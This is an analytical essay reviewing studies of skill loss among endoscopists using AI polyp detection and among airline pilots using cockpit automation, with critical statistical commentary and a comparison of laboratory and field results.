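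Mori also helped run a study designed to detect a lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked without CADe, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The study covers 5,013 examinations. Six of the endoscopists were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

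The researchers used the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, rather than the ADR. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory report.

| Group | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe | Odds ratio, after compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
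| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group did significantly worse after it stopped using the software. The experienced group is the one to compare with the Polish endoscopists, and its rate dropped by about 1 point. But the confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 0.76 to 1.12. Starting from 28.3 percent, those limits correspond to rates of about 23 and 31 percent. The data are therefore compatible with a loss of about 5 points, which would matter to a hospital.

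Rates fell for three of the six experienced endoscopists and rose for the other three. One dropped from 36.1 to 28.5 percent, and another rose from 14.3 to 27.7 percent. Pedersen and colleagues describe these endoscopists as having "deskilled" or "upskilled", but most of the changes probably mean very little. If an endoscopist whose true rate is 30 percent does 100 examinations in each of two phases, chance alone can easily make her results differ by 12 points.

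The experienced group's results also offer only limited reassurance, because these endoscopists may have paid little attention to the software. Their detection rate did not improve when it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked it. Some endoscopists found its sound disturbing. People who ignore a tool don't hand any work over to it, so they have no reason to lose skill. The study may show that endoscopists can have CADe running for months without harm when they mostly ignore it, which is a much less interesting finding than that they can rely on it without harm.

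The inexperienced group clearly did benefit. Their rate rose by almost 8 points with the software on, so their results afterwards should be more informative. But the last phase had little data, as three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in it.

Those small numbers also distort the group's average. These three endoscopists had lower detection rates than the other four from the start, and their share of the group's examinations fell from 44 percent before CADe to 12 percent after it. The later average therefore mostly reflects the other four. The detection rate rose from 37.5 to 38.8 percent among those four and fell from 24.7 to 17.9 percent among the three, so the group's rise from 31.9 to 36.3 percent came mainly from a change in who did the examinations. The study's statistical model accounts for differences between endoscopists, which is probably the main reason its odds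 ratio is close to 1 despite the rise in the average.

The phases came in a fixed order, with everyone working without the software first and last, so the comparison also captures anything else that changed over time. For the inexperienced endoscopists, the average examination in the last phase took place 17 months after the average one in the first. Doctors at that stage might be expected to improve in that time even without AI, so a flat result could conceal some failure to learn. Pedersen and colleagues mention this time effect, but they also cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so the hidden loss may be small or zero. A comparison group that never used CADe would have shown how much similar doctors improved without it.

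### Whether the two studies disagree

*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the research on deskilling inconsistent because one study suggested a decline and another found no change. The Polish result was statistically significant and the Norwegian one was not, but two estimates can fall on either side of the significance threshold and still be close to each other. The studies are inconsistent only if their estimates differ by more than chance would produce.

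Because odds ratios work by multiplication, the way to compare them is to divide one by the other:

0.69 / 0.93 ≈ 0.74

A result of 1 would mean that the odds of finding something changed by the same proportion in both countries. The margin of error has to combine the uncertainty in both studies, and the calculation uses logarithms, on which the confidence intervals are roughly symmetrical. The standard error of each study is the width of its interval on that scale divided by 3.92. This gives 0.132 for the Polish study and 0.099 for the experienced Norwegian group, and together

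√(0.132² + 0.099²) ≈ 0.165

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.74, calculated on the log scale, is 0.54 to 1.03. The interval includes 1, so the difference between the two studies could be due to chance. But the true ratio could also be near 0.54, which would mean the Polish endoscopists lost far more than the Norwegians.

The calculation also treats the two studies as if they had measured the same thing, and they hadn't.

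| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| What counts as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | Any polyp of 5 millimetres or more |
| Unaided rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Unaided rate later | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| AI-assisted examinations per endoscopist | About 39 | About 181 |
| AI use during the later unaided work | Continued with other patients | Had ended |

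The similar starting rates are a coincidence, since many adenomas are smaller than 5 millimetres and many polyps are not adenomas. Endoscopists in Norway estimated each polyp's size by eye, using an instrument for scale, so their rate could shift if they began to judge sizes differently.

This difference in measures could explain the results on its own. Suppose working with CADe makes endoscopists less alert to very small growths but does not affect how well they spot bigger ones. The ADR would then drop while the number of advanced adenomas stayed about the same, as happened in Poland. The Norwegian measure would hardly change, because it leaves out the small growths. Such a loss would matter less to patients than the fall in ADR suggests, since small adenomas are less likely to be dangerous.

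The experienced Norwegians did more than four times as many AI-assisted examinations per endoscopist as the Polish group, but their unaided rate dropped by less. This does not fit the idea that the loss grows with use. The comparison is rough, because the counts include only examinations that were part of each study, and the Norwegians may have paid the software less attention.

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise the difference in timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI with some patients during the months when researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori blur this distinction in their reply when they describe lower performance after AI was "withdrawn", because the Polish endoscopists were still using it for other examinations throughout that period.

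An endoscopist might work with CADe on Monday and without it on Tuesday. On Monday, because the boxes catch her eye whenever a polyp appears, she scans the screen a little less widely, as people did in the eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues. On Tuesday she still scans the same way. After several weeks without the software, she would probably search as she used to. A temporary change in attention like this would lower the unaided rate in Poland, where each spell of AI use renewed it, but would have little lasting effect in Norway.

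The Norwegian study could easily have missed such an effect, because it averaged over all examinations after the software was removed. Each experienced endoscopist did about 174 examinations in that phase. If her detection rate was 6 points lower for the first 30 and then recovered, her average for the phase would drop by only 1 point. The observed drop was about 1 point, but the margin of error is too wide for this to be evidence of a temporary decline. Weekly results from after the removal would be more useful than the average.

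Budzyń and colleagues also seem to have had motivation and attention in mind rather than forgetting. Scientific American quotes them as writing that constant exposure can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. An endoscopist who isn't concentrating still has her skill. Her lapse would be bad for her patients that day, but it would not build up over five years into an inability to see polyps. Similarly, the engineer might review code carelessly on a project her AI tool doesn't cover, because she is used to the tool's comments, then do as well as ever after two weeks without them.

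### Three years in one Japanese hospital

One Japanese hospital where endoscopists switched back and forth between AI and unaided work did not see the same fall in detection, which suggests that switching alone is not enough to cause it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists there from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed CADe in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The endoscopists therefore worked unaided while the software was still in use in other rooms, much as in Poland, but for three years instead of three months.

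The study compared 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. It classed endoscopists as high detectors if their ADR before CADe was at least 25 percent, and as low detectors if it was lower. In unaided examinations, the high detectors kept up a higher rate, and the low detectors' rate did not change significantly.

Okumura and colleagues tracked performance over time with a running total called a cumulative sum. With a target of 25 percent, for example, an endoscopist might gain 0.75 points for each examination in which she finds an adenoma and lose 0.25 for each in which she doesn't. If she finds adenomas in exactly 25 percent of patients, the total stays near zero. At 30 percent it rises by about 5 points every 100 examinations, and at 20 percent it falls by the same amount. A lasting decline in her detection rate bends the plotted line downward. The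 method detects gradual changes well, but a steadily rising line means only that the endoscopist is above the target, not that she is improving.

The study counts against a loss of skill that accumulates with use. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, overstates this result by calling it "robust evidence" that long-term CADe use does not deskill endoscopists. The editorial acknowledges that the study took place at one centre, included no beginners and had developers of CADe systems on its team. It also says that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although every endoscopist in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

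Pedersen and colleagues add that endoscopists may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if ordinary practice had raised the high detectors' unaided rate by 4 points and CADe had lowered it by 3, the rate would still have gone up. Again, the two effects can't be separated because there is no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the software.

A letter published in February 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, points out that in the same data, endoscopists found adenomas of 6 millimetres or more, and invasive cancers, significantly more often in the rooms without CADe. The rate of invasive cancer in those rooms was more than double the rate in rooms with CADe. The letter suggests that the software distracts endoscopists with trivial growths, so they miss serious ones.

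A simpler explanation may be that the two sets of rooms had different patients. Invasive cancers are often large and obvious, and it is hard to believe that a few extra boxes on the screen would make experienced endoscopists overlook half of them. The researchers matched patients on recorded characteristics but did not randomly assign them. If patients more likely to have cancer tended to go to the rooms without CADe, the unaided detection rate would look better than it should. That would hide a decline over time only if the tendency grew stronger over the three years, but it does make the study less reassuring than its size suggests.

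### Endoscopists who learned with the software

The Polish and Japanese endoscopists had learned to find polyps before CADe existed. Trainees who learn with it risk never-skilling, because if they wait for its boxes to appear, they may never develop a good search pattern of their own.

Orzeszko and colleagues found the opposite at a centre in Poland. They compared three endoscopists who had trained with CADe with three who had trained without it. All six had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The study covered the first 1,000 examinations each did without AI after training, 6,000 in all.

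The endoscopists who had trained with CADe had an ADR of 35.5 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flat and harder to see, in 12.5 percent of patients, compared with 7.1 percent for the others. Detection of advanced adenomas differed little (5.1 and 4.6 percent), but those results were missing for more than a quarter of the patients.

Orzeszko and colleagues think that trainees learned good habits from the software. It raises many false alarms, and a trainee who has to check each one may learn to look at the lining more closely. The endoscopists who had trained with it also spent longer on each inspection, typically 9 minutes rather than 8, although these times were missing for 38 percent of patients. If they are right, CADe is more like the AI tutors that give hints than the chatbot that answered fraction problems. A box shows the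 trainee where to look, but she still has to bring the polyp into view and decide what it is.

The weakness of the study is that it compared only six endoscopists. The confidence interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, reflects the large number of patients but doesn't account for differences between endoscopists, which are large. In one study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 percent. If newly trained endoscopists' true rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the average rates of two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by 5 points or more about one time in five, even with identical training. The study's groups weren't randomly chosen, and the trainees had various mentors, whose skill may have affected how well they learned.

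The inexperienced endoscopists in Norway do not seem to have learned as much from the software. While it was on, their odds of finding a polyp of at least 5 millimetres were 1.43 times as high as before. Once it was off, they were 1.03 times as high as before, so the software seems to have helped mainly while it was in use. However, the endoscopists averaged only about 93 examinations with CADe, while the trainees in Poland did at least 500 during their training, and a habit of close inspection may take more than 93 examinations to form. The confidence interval for the 1.03 ratio, 0.79 to 1.34, is also wide enough that the Norwegian group could have kept a good part of what they gained or ended up somewhat worse than they began.

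## Airline pilots and cockpit automation

The endoscopists in these studies had used their software for about three years at most. Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, so researchers can test people who have worked with it for most of their careers. They have found good evidence that pilots who get little practice fly less precisely by hand, but much less evidence that supervising automation makes pilots worse at noticing and handling its failures.

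### What each system takes over

To fly an airliner by hand, a pilot reads her instruments, works out how to move the controls and moves them. A flight director calculates the movement needed and shows it on her display for her to follow. An autopilot moves the controls as well, and an autothrottle sets the engine power.

A flight management computer takes over navigation. Before departure, the pilots enter the route as a series of points, with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer then tracks the aircraft's position, detects when it reaches each point and directs it to the next. The Boeing 747-400 also has an alerting system that monitors the instruments, announces failures and suggests remedies for many of them.

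Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) point out in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that pilots still have two ways to stay in practice. Many airlines let them switch the automation off from time to time. Pilots also have to check the automation's output, for example by estimating for themselves when to start descending and comparing that with the computer's result. This checking is more like the engineer's code review than manual flying is.

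### Four months without flying

In the classic study of forgetting in pilots, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments, had them stop flying altogether and retested them four months later. According to Casner and colleagues' summary, the participants kept most of their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures, keeping track of the remaining steps and picturing where the aircraft was, deteriorated significantly. General research on forgetting also found that people retained physical skills better than cognitive ones.

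Mengelkoch and colleagues tested the same people before and after the break, which few later studies of pilots have done. But they studied newly learned skills that went completely unused, whereas working airline pilots fly every week, mostly with the automation on.

### Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working 747-400 pilots, all volunteers, in a simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying, 73 percent of it in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew for about five hours, into an airport most had never used. A second pilot carried out tasks on request but, unlike a real colleague, never pointed out mistakes.

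In the first part, the pilots followed a programmed route under three conditions: with full automation, by hand while following the flight director, and by hand using only the basic instruments, which pilots call raw data. Pilots made an error if they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or if they went so far off course that the course needle reached the end of its scale.

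In the second part, the pilots navigated without the flight management computer, using the radio beacons that it had largely replaced. All 16 had trained with these beacons, but none still practised with them. The hand-flying figures in the table combine flights with and without the flight director.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Hold course, speed and altitude on arrival, autopilot on | 5 of 144 (3%) |
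| The same, flying by hand | 29 of 288 (10%) |
| Hold course, speed and altitude on the approach, by hand | 6 of 256 (2%) |
| The same after abandoning the landing, by hand | 18 of 128 (14%) |
| Navigate without the computer, all tasks | 27 of 160 (17%) |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
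| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 (19%) |

Casner and colleagues conclude that the pilots' control skills were largely intact, if a little rusty, and that their cognitive skills had suffered more. Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the beacons correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use them. They made the serious errors when they did not consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the navigation without any of these errors.

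The difference between the two kinds of task doesn't show which skill had declined, because navigating by beacon may always have been harder than holding a course. The pilots may have made nearly as many navigation errors twenty years earlier. Casner and colleagues couldn't rule this out, because they had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, such as pilots of older aircraft who still navigated by beacon every day.

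### Instruments that gave false readings

Casner and colleagues also tested how the pilots handled equipment failures, which is the part of the study most like overseeing an AI. They secretly disabled the alerting system's warnings and then introduced three faults, one at a time. The pilots had to spot each fault themselves, much as the engineer has to spot the double refund when her AI tool doesn't mention it.

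The pilots were good at noticing that something was wrong but less good at acting on it. Across the three faults, a pilot failed to report a problem only once. When a pilot's own altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, another altimeter in the cockpit was still correct, but only 11 of the 16 pilots checked it. Twelve strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who hadn't checked. When the heading indicator was wrong, 10 pilots checked another one and 6 flew off their heading.

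The third fault made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the control column shook, a warning that the aircraft was close to stalling (losing lift from its wings). Half of the pilots resolved the problem after at most two of these warnings, while the other half had between 4 and 13.

Oversight capacity includes acting on an error in time, as well as noticing that something is odd. But here too, there is no baseline to show that the pilots had ever done better. Pilots who said they sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

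### Where the pilots' minds were

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. With the autopilot on, their minds were on something else 20.0 percent of the time. This fell to 11.7 percent when they flew by hand with the flight director and to 6.9 percent when they flew on raw data.

Casner and colleagues use a correlation to link pilots' attention to lasting skill. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (r = 0.76). Mind wandering had no significant relationship with errors in handling the controls. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots have fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigates, and that their skills have declined as a result. If so, checking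 an automated system can keep people in practice only if they think through the task as the system performs it.

Some pilots may instead be less attentive in general, which would make them both daydream more and navigate worse without any loss of skill. The sample was also only 16 people, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between daydreaming and navigation errors runs from about 0.09 to 0.83, so the true relationship could be very weak. To test whether daydreaming erodes navigation skill, researchers could ask some pilots to follow the computer's navigation closely for a year and compare them with pilots who weren't asked to.

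### Recent practice and total experience

Larger studies have examined whether pilots who fly by hand more often are better at it. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline on a demanding simulator approach with one engine dead, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. In the month before the test, the pilots had each flown between zero and ten approaches largely by hand.

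An examiner rated 78 percent of the pilots as flying to the standard the airline wanted and 22 percent as tolerable but weaker. Total flying hours did not predict any measure of performance, but pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held their speed more steadily on the approach (r = −0.44 between the number of manual approaches and the variation in speed).

The evidence that recent practice matters more than long-term experience is weaker than it first appears. Ebbatson compared both with more than 70 measures of performance, most of which describe how the pilot moved the controls. Recent approaches were significantly related to 12 of them, and career hours in less automated aircraft to 6. But the p-values show that he used a more lenient, one-sided test for recent practice. A correlation of about −0.38 has a p-value of 0.005 in the results for recent practice and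 0.010 in those for career hours. If he had used the stricter test for both, recent approaches would be significantly related to 5 measures and career hours to 6, and chance alone would produce three or four. However, the result for speed would remain significant under the stricter test, and career hours were not related to any measure of how accurately the aircraft flew.

Pilots also have some choice about when to fly by hand. Those who are good at it may do it more often, just as the people who turned down AI answers in the fraction experiment may have been more diligent to begin with.

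*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) largely avoids this problem by comparing pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. An airline's staff randomly selected 126 of its pilots, and each flew a simulator approach on raw data. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes the four groups of pilots.

| Group | Pilots | Average flying hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
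|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

The design is useful because practice and experience don't rise together. The short-haul captains had left flight school about six years before the long-haul first officers, but they landed about seven times as often. Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and the long-haul pilots were less accurate. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school.

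The two fleets also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and the much heavier A340. Airbus designed them to handle alike, but the difference could still explain some of the gap.

The study is better evidence that a lack of practice weakens control skills than that automation does, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that automation "erodes" flying skills. Both fleets had very similar automation, and the main difference was how often the pilots landed. Long-haul pilots would get few landings even without an autopilot, because each flight lasts so long. Automation would also weaken these skills to the extent that it reduces practice.

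### Whether fine control survives

Casner and colleagues found pilots' control skills largely intact, while Haslbeck and Hoermann found them eroded. Much of this conflict comes from how each study measured errors. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far each pilot strayed from the ideal path, so they could detect much smaller differences.

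An earlier report from the same research group, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues), shows how both results can be true. It compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, many of whom were probably also among the 126. Cockpit displays mark distance from the ideal path in dots, and licensing rules allow pilots to deviate by up to one dot. The captains' largest drift to the right averaged 0.65 dots, compared with 0.30 for the first officers. The difference in precision is large, but Casner's method would have recorded no error at either distance.

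Seven of the 27 captains and 2 of the 30 first officers exceeded the legal limit of one dot at some point. A difference this large between groups this size would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the evidence that more captains exceed the limit is weaker than the evidence that they fly less precisely.

The studies also differed in how much their pilots' practice varied. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots with little practice to pilots with a lot. Casner's 16 participants all flew the 747-400, mainly a long-haul aircraft, and only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. He found no link between recent practice and control errors, but practice varied so little among his participants that he was unlikely to find one.

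So pilots with little practice probably lose some precision while most stay within safe limits. Similarly, the engineer might take longer to read a function than she did five years ago and still catch every double refund. Her decline would then show up in a test of her speed but not in a test of the bugs she catches.

A third study had worse results than the first two. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes a test of 30 experienced airline pilots on basic instruments. On a five-point scale where 4 met the official standard, they averaged 3.2 on take-offs and 2.4 on holding patterns, the loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land. Holding patterns require pilots to plan turns and track their position, so the lower score fits Casner's view that cognitive skills suffer more, though holding patterns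 may simply be harder.

Pilots disagree about whether their manual skills have declined. In Ebbatson's study, 77 percent said that flying a highly automated aircraft had weakened them. The 30 pilots in the other study had overestimated their manual skills, and 80 percent of them said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Macnamara and colleagues suggest that people may not notice their own decline. That could be true of some pilots, but many others believe they have declined.

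### Testing the same pilots again

Most of this evidence is cross-sectional. Researchers tested each pilot once and compared different pilots, so they did not observe anyone's skill decline. The long-haul captains may fly less precisely because they have had less practice, but nobody measured how well they flew before they moved to long-haul.

One three-year study tested 118 pilots every year on the same simulator flights to learn about age and expertise. NEJM Clinician reports that the oldest pilots did worse than younger ones at the start but declined less over time. Haslbeck and colleagues read the results as showing no strong decline in the landing skills of experienced pilots. The study didn't compare pilots who used automation more with those who used it less, and repeating the same test may have given everyone useful practice.

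The pandemic grounded many pilots in 2020, which made it possible to study what happened when they returned. Rajee Olaganathan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University searched a database of incident reports for cases linked to a lack of proficiency. Fortune (2021) reports that she found one case in the eight months before March 2020 and ten in the eight months after. All ten described problems with landing.

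An increase from one report to ten is unlikely to be chance, and fewer flights took place in the later period, so the rate per flight rose even more. However, pilots who knew they were out of practice may have been quicker to blame an awkward landing on lack of practice. Ten reports are also very few for an entire industry.

*The role of self study in addressing competency decline among airline pilots* presents a survey of 234 grounded pilots. They had expected manual flying to suffer most, but said it came back quickly once they resumed work, while other kinds of proficiency took longer. This matches the pattern Mengelkoch and colleagues found, although the pilots were judging their own skills.

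*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) tested these other skills directly for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It compared eight current pilots with eight who had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of the automation itself, including how the flight management system and autopilot work together, was the most vulnerable to decay. Pilots who had been away longest also gathered and combined information slightly less often. The researchers later brought pilots back for a second round, but with at most 24 people they could detect only large changes.

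These losses came from not flying at all, so Lubold's finding suggests, if anything, that working pilots keep their knowledge of the automation because they use it every day. Similarly, the engineer would probably get better at directing her agent over five years, whether or not her ability to work without it declined.

### What the regulators did

The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (January 2013) alerted airlines to an increase in manual handling errors. It said that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills and could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It encouraged but did not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, such as when the workload was low, and to emphasise manual flying in training.

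Three years later, the Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not know whether the advice had worked. The agency had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that automation was in use 90 percent of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. Only two of the nine randomly selected airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

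Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One told pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. EASA, the European regulator, has described a similar range of policies in Europe, from using full automation except during take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible.

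The auditors also looked at how airlines taught pilots to monitor the automation, and found that only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans they reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it, beyond listening for the remarks pilots are supposed to make aloud. The auditors asked the FAA to develop measures of how well pilots monitor. The agency agreed to define what monitoring involves but rejected such measures as a basis for training. The airline industry had not settled how to measure good monitoring despite decades of experience, so a company with 40 code reviewers probably hasn't either.

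A 2013 rule, which took effect several years later, requires airline pilots to practise manual arrivals and departures in training. They must also practise handling the loss of reliable airspeed readings, which troubled Casner's participants. But the FAA has not said how much manual flying is enough. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) warns airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for them.

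Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, tries to calculate how often pilots need to practise. The model assumes that skill decays exponentially without practice:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is the pilot's skill at the start, t is the time without practice and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov credits Casner and colleagues with finding that cognitive flying skills decline by about 30 percent in four months. That makes λ about 0.09 per month. At that rate, skill would take two and a half months to fall to the minimum Leonidov accepts, 80 percent of its starting level.

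Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, and nobody took a break, so they could not have found such a decline. They do report that mind wandering accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in navigation performance, and they describe the four-month break in Mengelkoch's experiment. Leonidov may have combined these two figures. Either way, the formula can't give a reliable practice schedule until someone measures the rate of forgetting.

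### How far pilots resemble other overseers

Evidence from aviation supports the claim that trained professionals can lose precision when they get little practice, and that the loss lasts longer than a single session. The long-haul and short-haul pilots flew the same scenario, so a temporary effect of using the autopilot that day can't easily explain the difference between them.

The evidence on whether the loss keeps growing is less worrying. Recent practice seems to affect a pilot's skill more than the amount of automated flying in her career. That amount should matter a great deal if every year with automation took away a little more skill. The evidence fits a loss that levels off once the practice a pilot gets makes up for what she forgets between flights.

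However, many of the experienced pilots learned to fly before modern automation. Casner's participants had averaged nearly 5,000 hours in aircraft without a flight management computer. Like Bainbridge's former manual operators, they may still be relying on what they learned then. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to future pilots if airlines reduce basic training.

Regular testing also sets pilots apart from most people who oversee AI. The pilots in Haslbeck and colleagues' study had four simulator sessions a year, and those in Ebbatson's had all just passed a licence check. Sessions and checks like these give pilots practice at handling failures and reveal who needs more training. A pilot whose skills had badly declined might have had to retrain or leave the job before researchers could test her. The studies therefore show how well skills survive when an industry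 works to maintain them. A code reviewer whose employer never tests her could lose more skill than these pilots did.

One pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot "as soon as they can" during the checks, to reduce the risk of a mistake. A pilot can therefore pass parts of a check without showing how well she flies by hand.

In other ways, the engineer's job is easier. A pilot whose airspeed readings fail may have seconds to respond, while the engineer can spend an hour on a suspicious function, look up what she has forgotten and run a test. But Casner's pilots nearly always noticed the faults because their instruments disagreed or the aircraft behaved strangely. The double refund produces no such sign during a review, so the engineer will notice it only if she thinks to ask what happens when the bank's server is slow.

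## How often laboratory findings have held up in practice

The studies of endoscopists and pilots leave much unknown about how years of AI use affect professionals. Another way to judge the short experiments is to look at whether other laboratory findings held up outside the laboratory. Psychologists have compared hundreds of such results.

### Pairs of laboratory and field results

In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) collected 38 pairs of average effects, each with one from laboratory studies and one from field studies. They took the pairs from meta-analyses, which combine many studies of one topic. The laboratory and field studies in a pair shared a cause and outcome only broadly. In the laboratory, aggression often means sending electric shocks or blasts of noise to someone the participant never meets, whereas a real assault usually involves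 people who know each other. Even so, anonymity made people more aggressive in both settings, with an effect size (d) of 0.57 in the laboratory and 0.44 in the field.

Across the 38 pairs, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.73, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some pairs matched much less closely than this suggests. Social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, had an effect size (d) of 0.47 in the laboratory and 0.25 in the field. Ingratiating yourself with an evaluator helped in university studies (d = 0.38) but was slightly harmful elsewhere (d = −0.07).

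Gregory Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. The correlation was 0.71 without one extreme pair and 0.64 with it, but it varied a lot between branches of psychology. In industrial-organisational psychology, which studies people at work, it was 0.89, and only 2 of 71 effects changed direction between the laboratory and the field. In social psychology it was 0.53, and 21 of 80 effects changed direction. Across all branches, 30 of 215 effects (14 percent) changed direction.

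The better of these two records may not apply to withdrawal tests with AI, even though they concern work and learning. Mitchell could not establish why research on work carries over so well. He suggested, among other possibilities, that its researchers have long distrusted laboratory studies and so may take more care over whether their results will generalise. The fact that people use fractions at work doesn't show that a Prolific study with three fraction problems was designed with that care.

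The size of the laboratory effect also mattered. Mitchell expressed every effect as a correlation (r) between cause and outcome. For two groups of equal size, a small r is about half the corresponding d.

| Laboratory effect | Equivalent d | Pairs | Correlation between laboratory and field | Changed direction in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (r up to 0.20) | Up to 0.41 | 112 | 0.47 | 22.7% |
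| Medium (r from 0.20 to 0.40) | 0.41 to 0.87 | 66 | 0.56 | 6.1% |
| Large (r above 0.40) | Above 0.87 | 38 | 0.83 | 2.6% |

The d of 0.19 from the second fraction experiment falls in the top row, where almost a quarter of the effects reversed. Shen and Tamkin's 0.74 falls in the middle row, if an estimate from 52 people is about right. The reversal rates in these rows are probably too low for both results, because most of Mitchell's effects were averages over several studies, which are more reliable than a single experiment.

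The record also favours successful topics. Anderson and colleagues point out that a topic needs a lot of research before it can have a meta-analysis, and researchers tend to stay with topics where their experiments work. *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (Coppock and Green, 2015) found a similar correlation, 0.73, in a small set of paired social science experiments. Coppock and Green warned that researchers had put the pairs together ad hoc and reported results selectively. In one pair, on bribery, the laboratory participants were Canadian university students and the field participants were temporary workers in Burkina Faso.

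### Why a high correlation leaves the size uncertain

If four effects measure 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the laboratory and 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 in the field, the correlation between the two sets is 1 because their order and relative spacing match. Yet each effect is three quarters smaller in the field.

In Mitchell's data, laboratory and field effects differed by only 0.01 on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, slightly more than the average effect of 0.17. A typical laboratory effect could easily turn out to be about zero in the field, or twice as large. The Psychologist likewise concluded from his results that the good general record of laboratory findings doesn't show that a given effect will have the same strength, or even the same direction, at work.

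### Published trials and trials at scale

Other research has found much smaller effects in practice than in trials published in journals. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) studied nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a reminder letter or a simpler form. They compared nudge trials from academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. Nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the units' trials.

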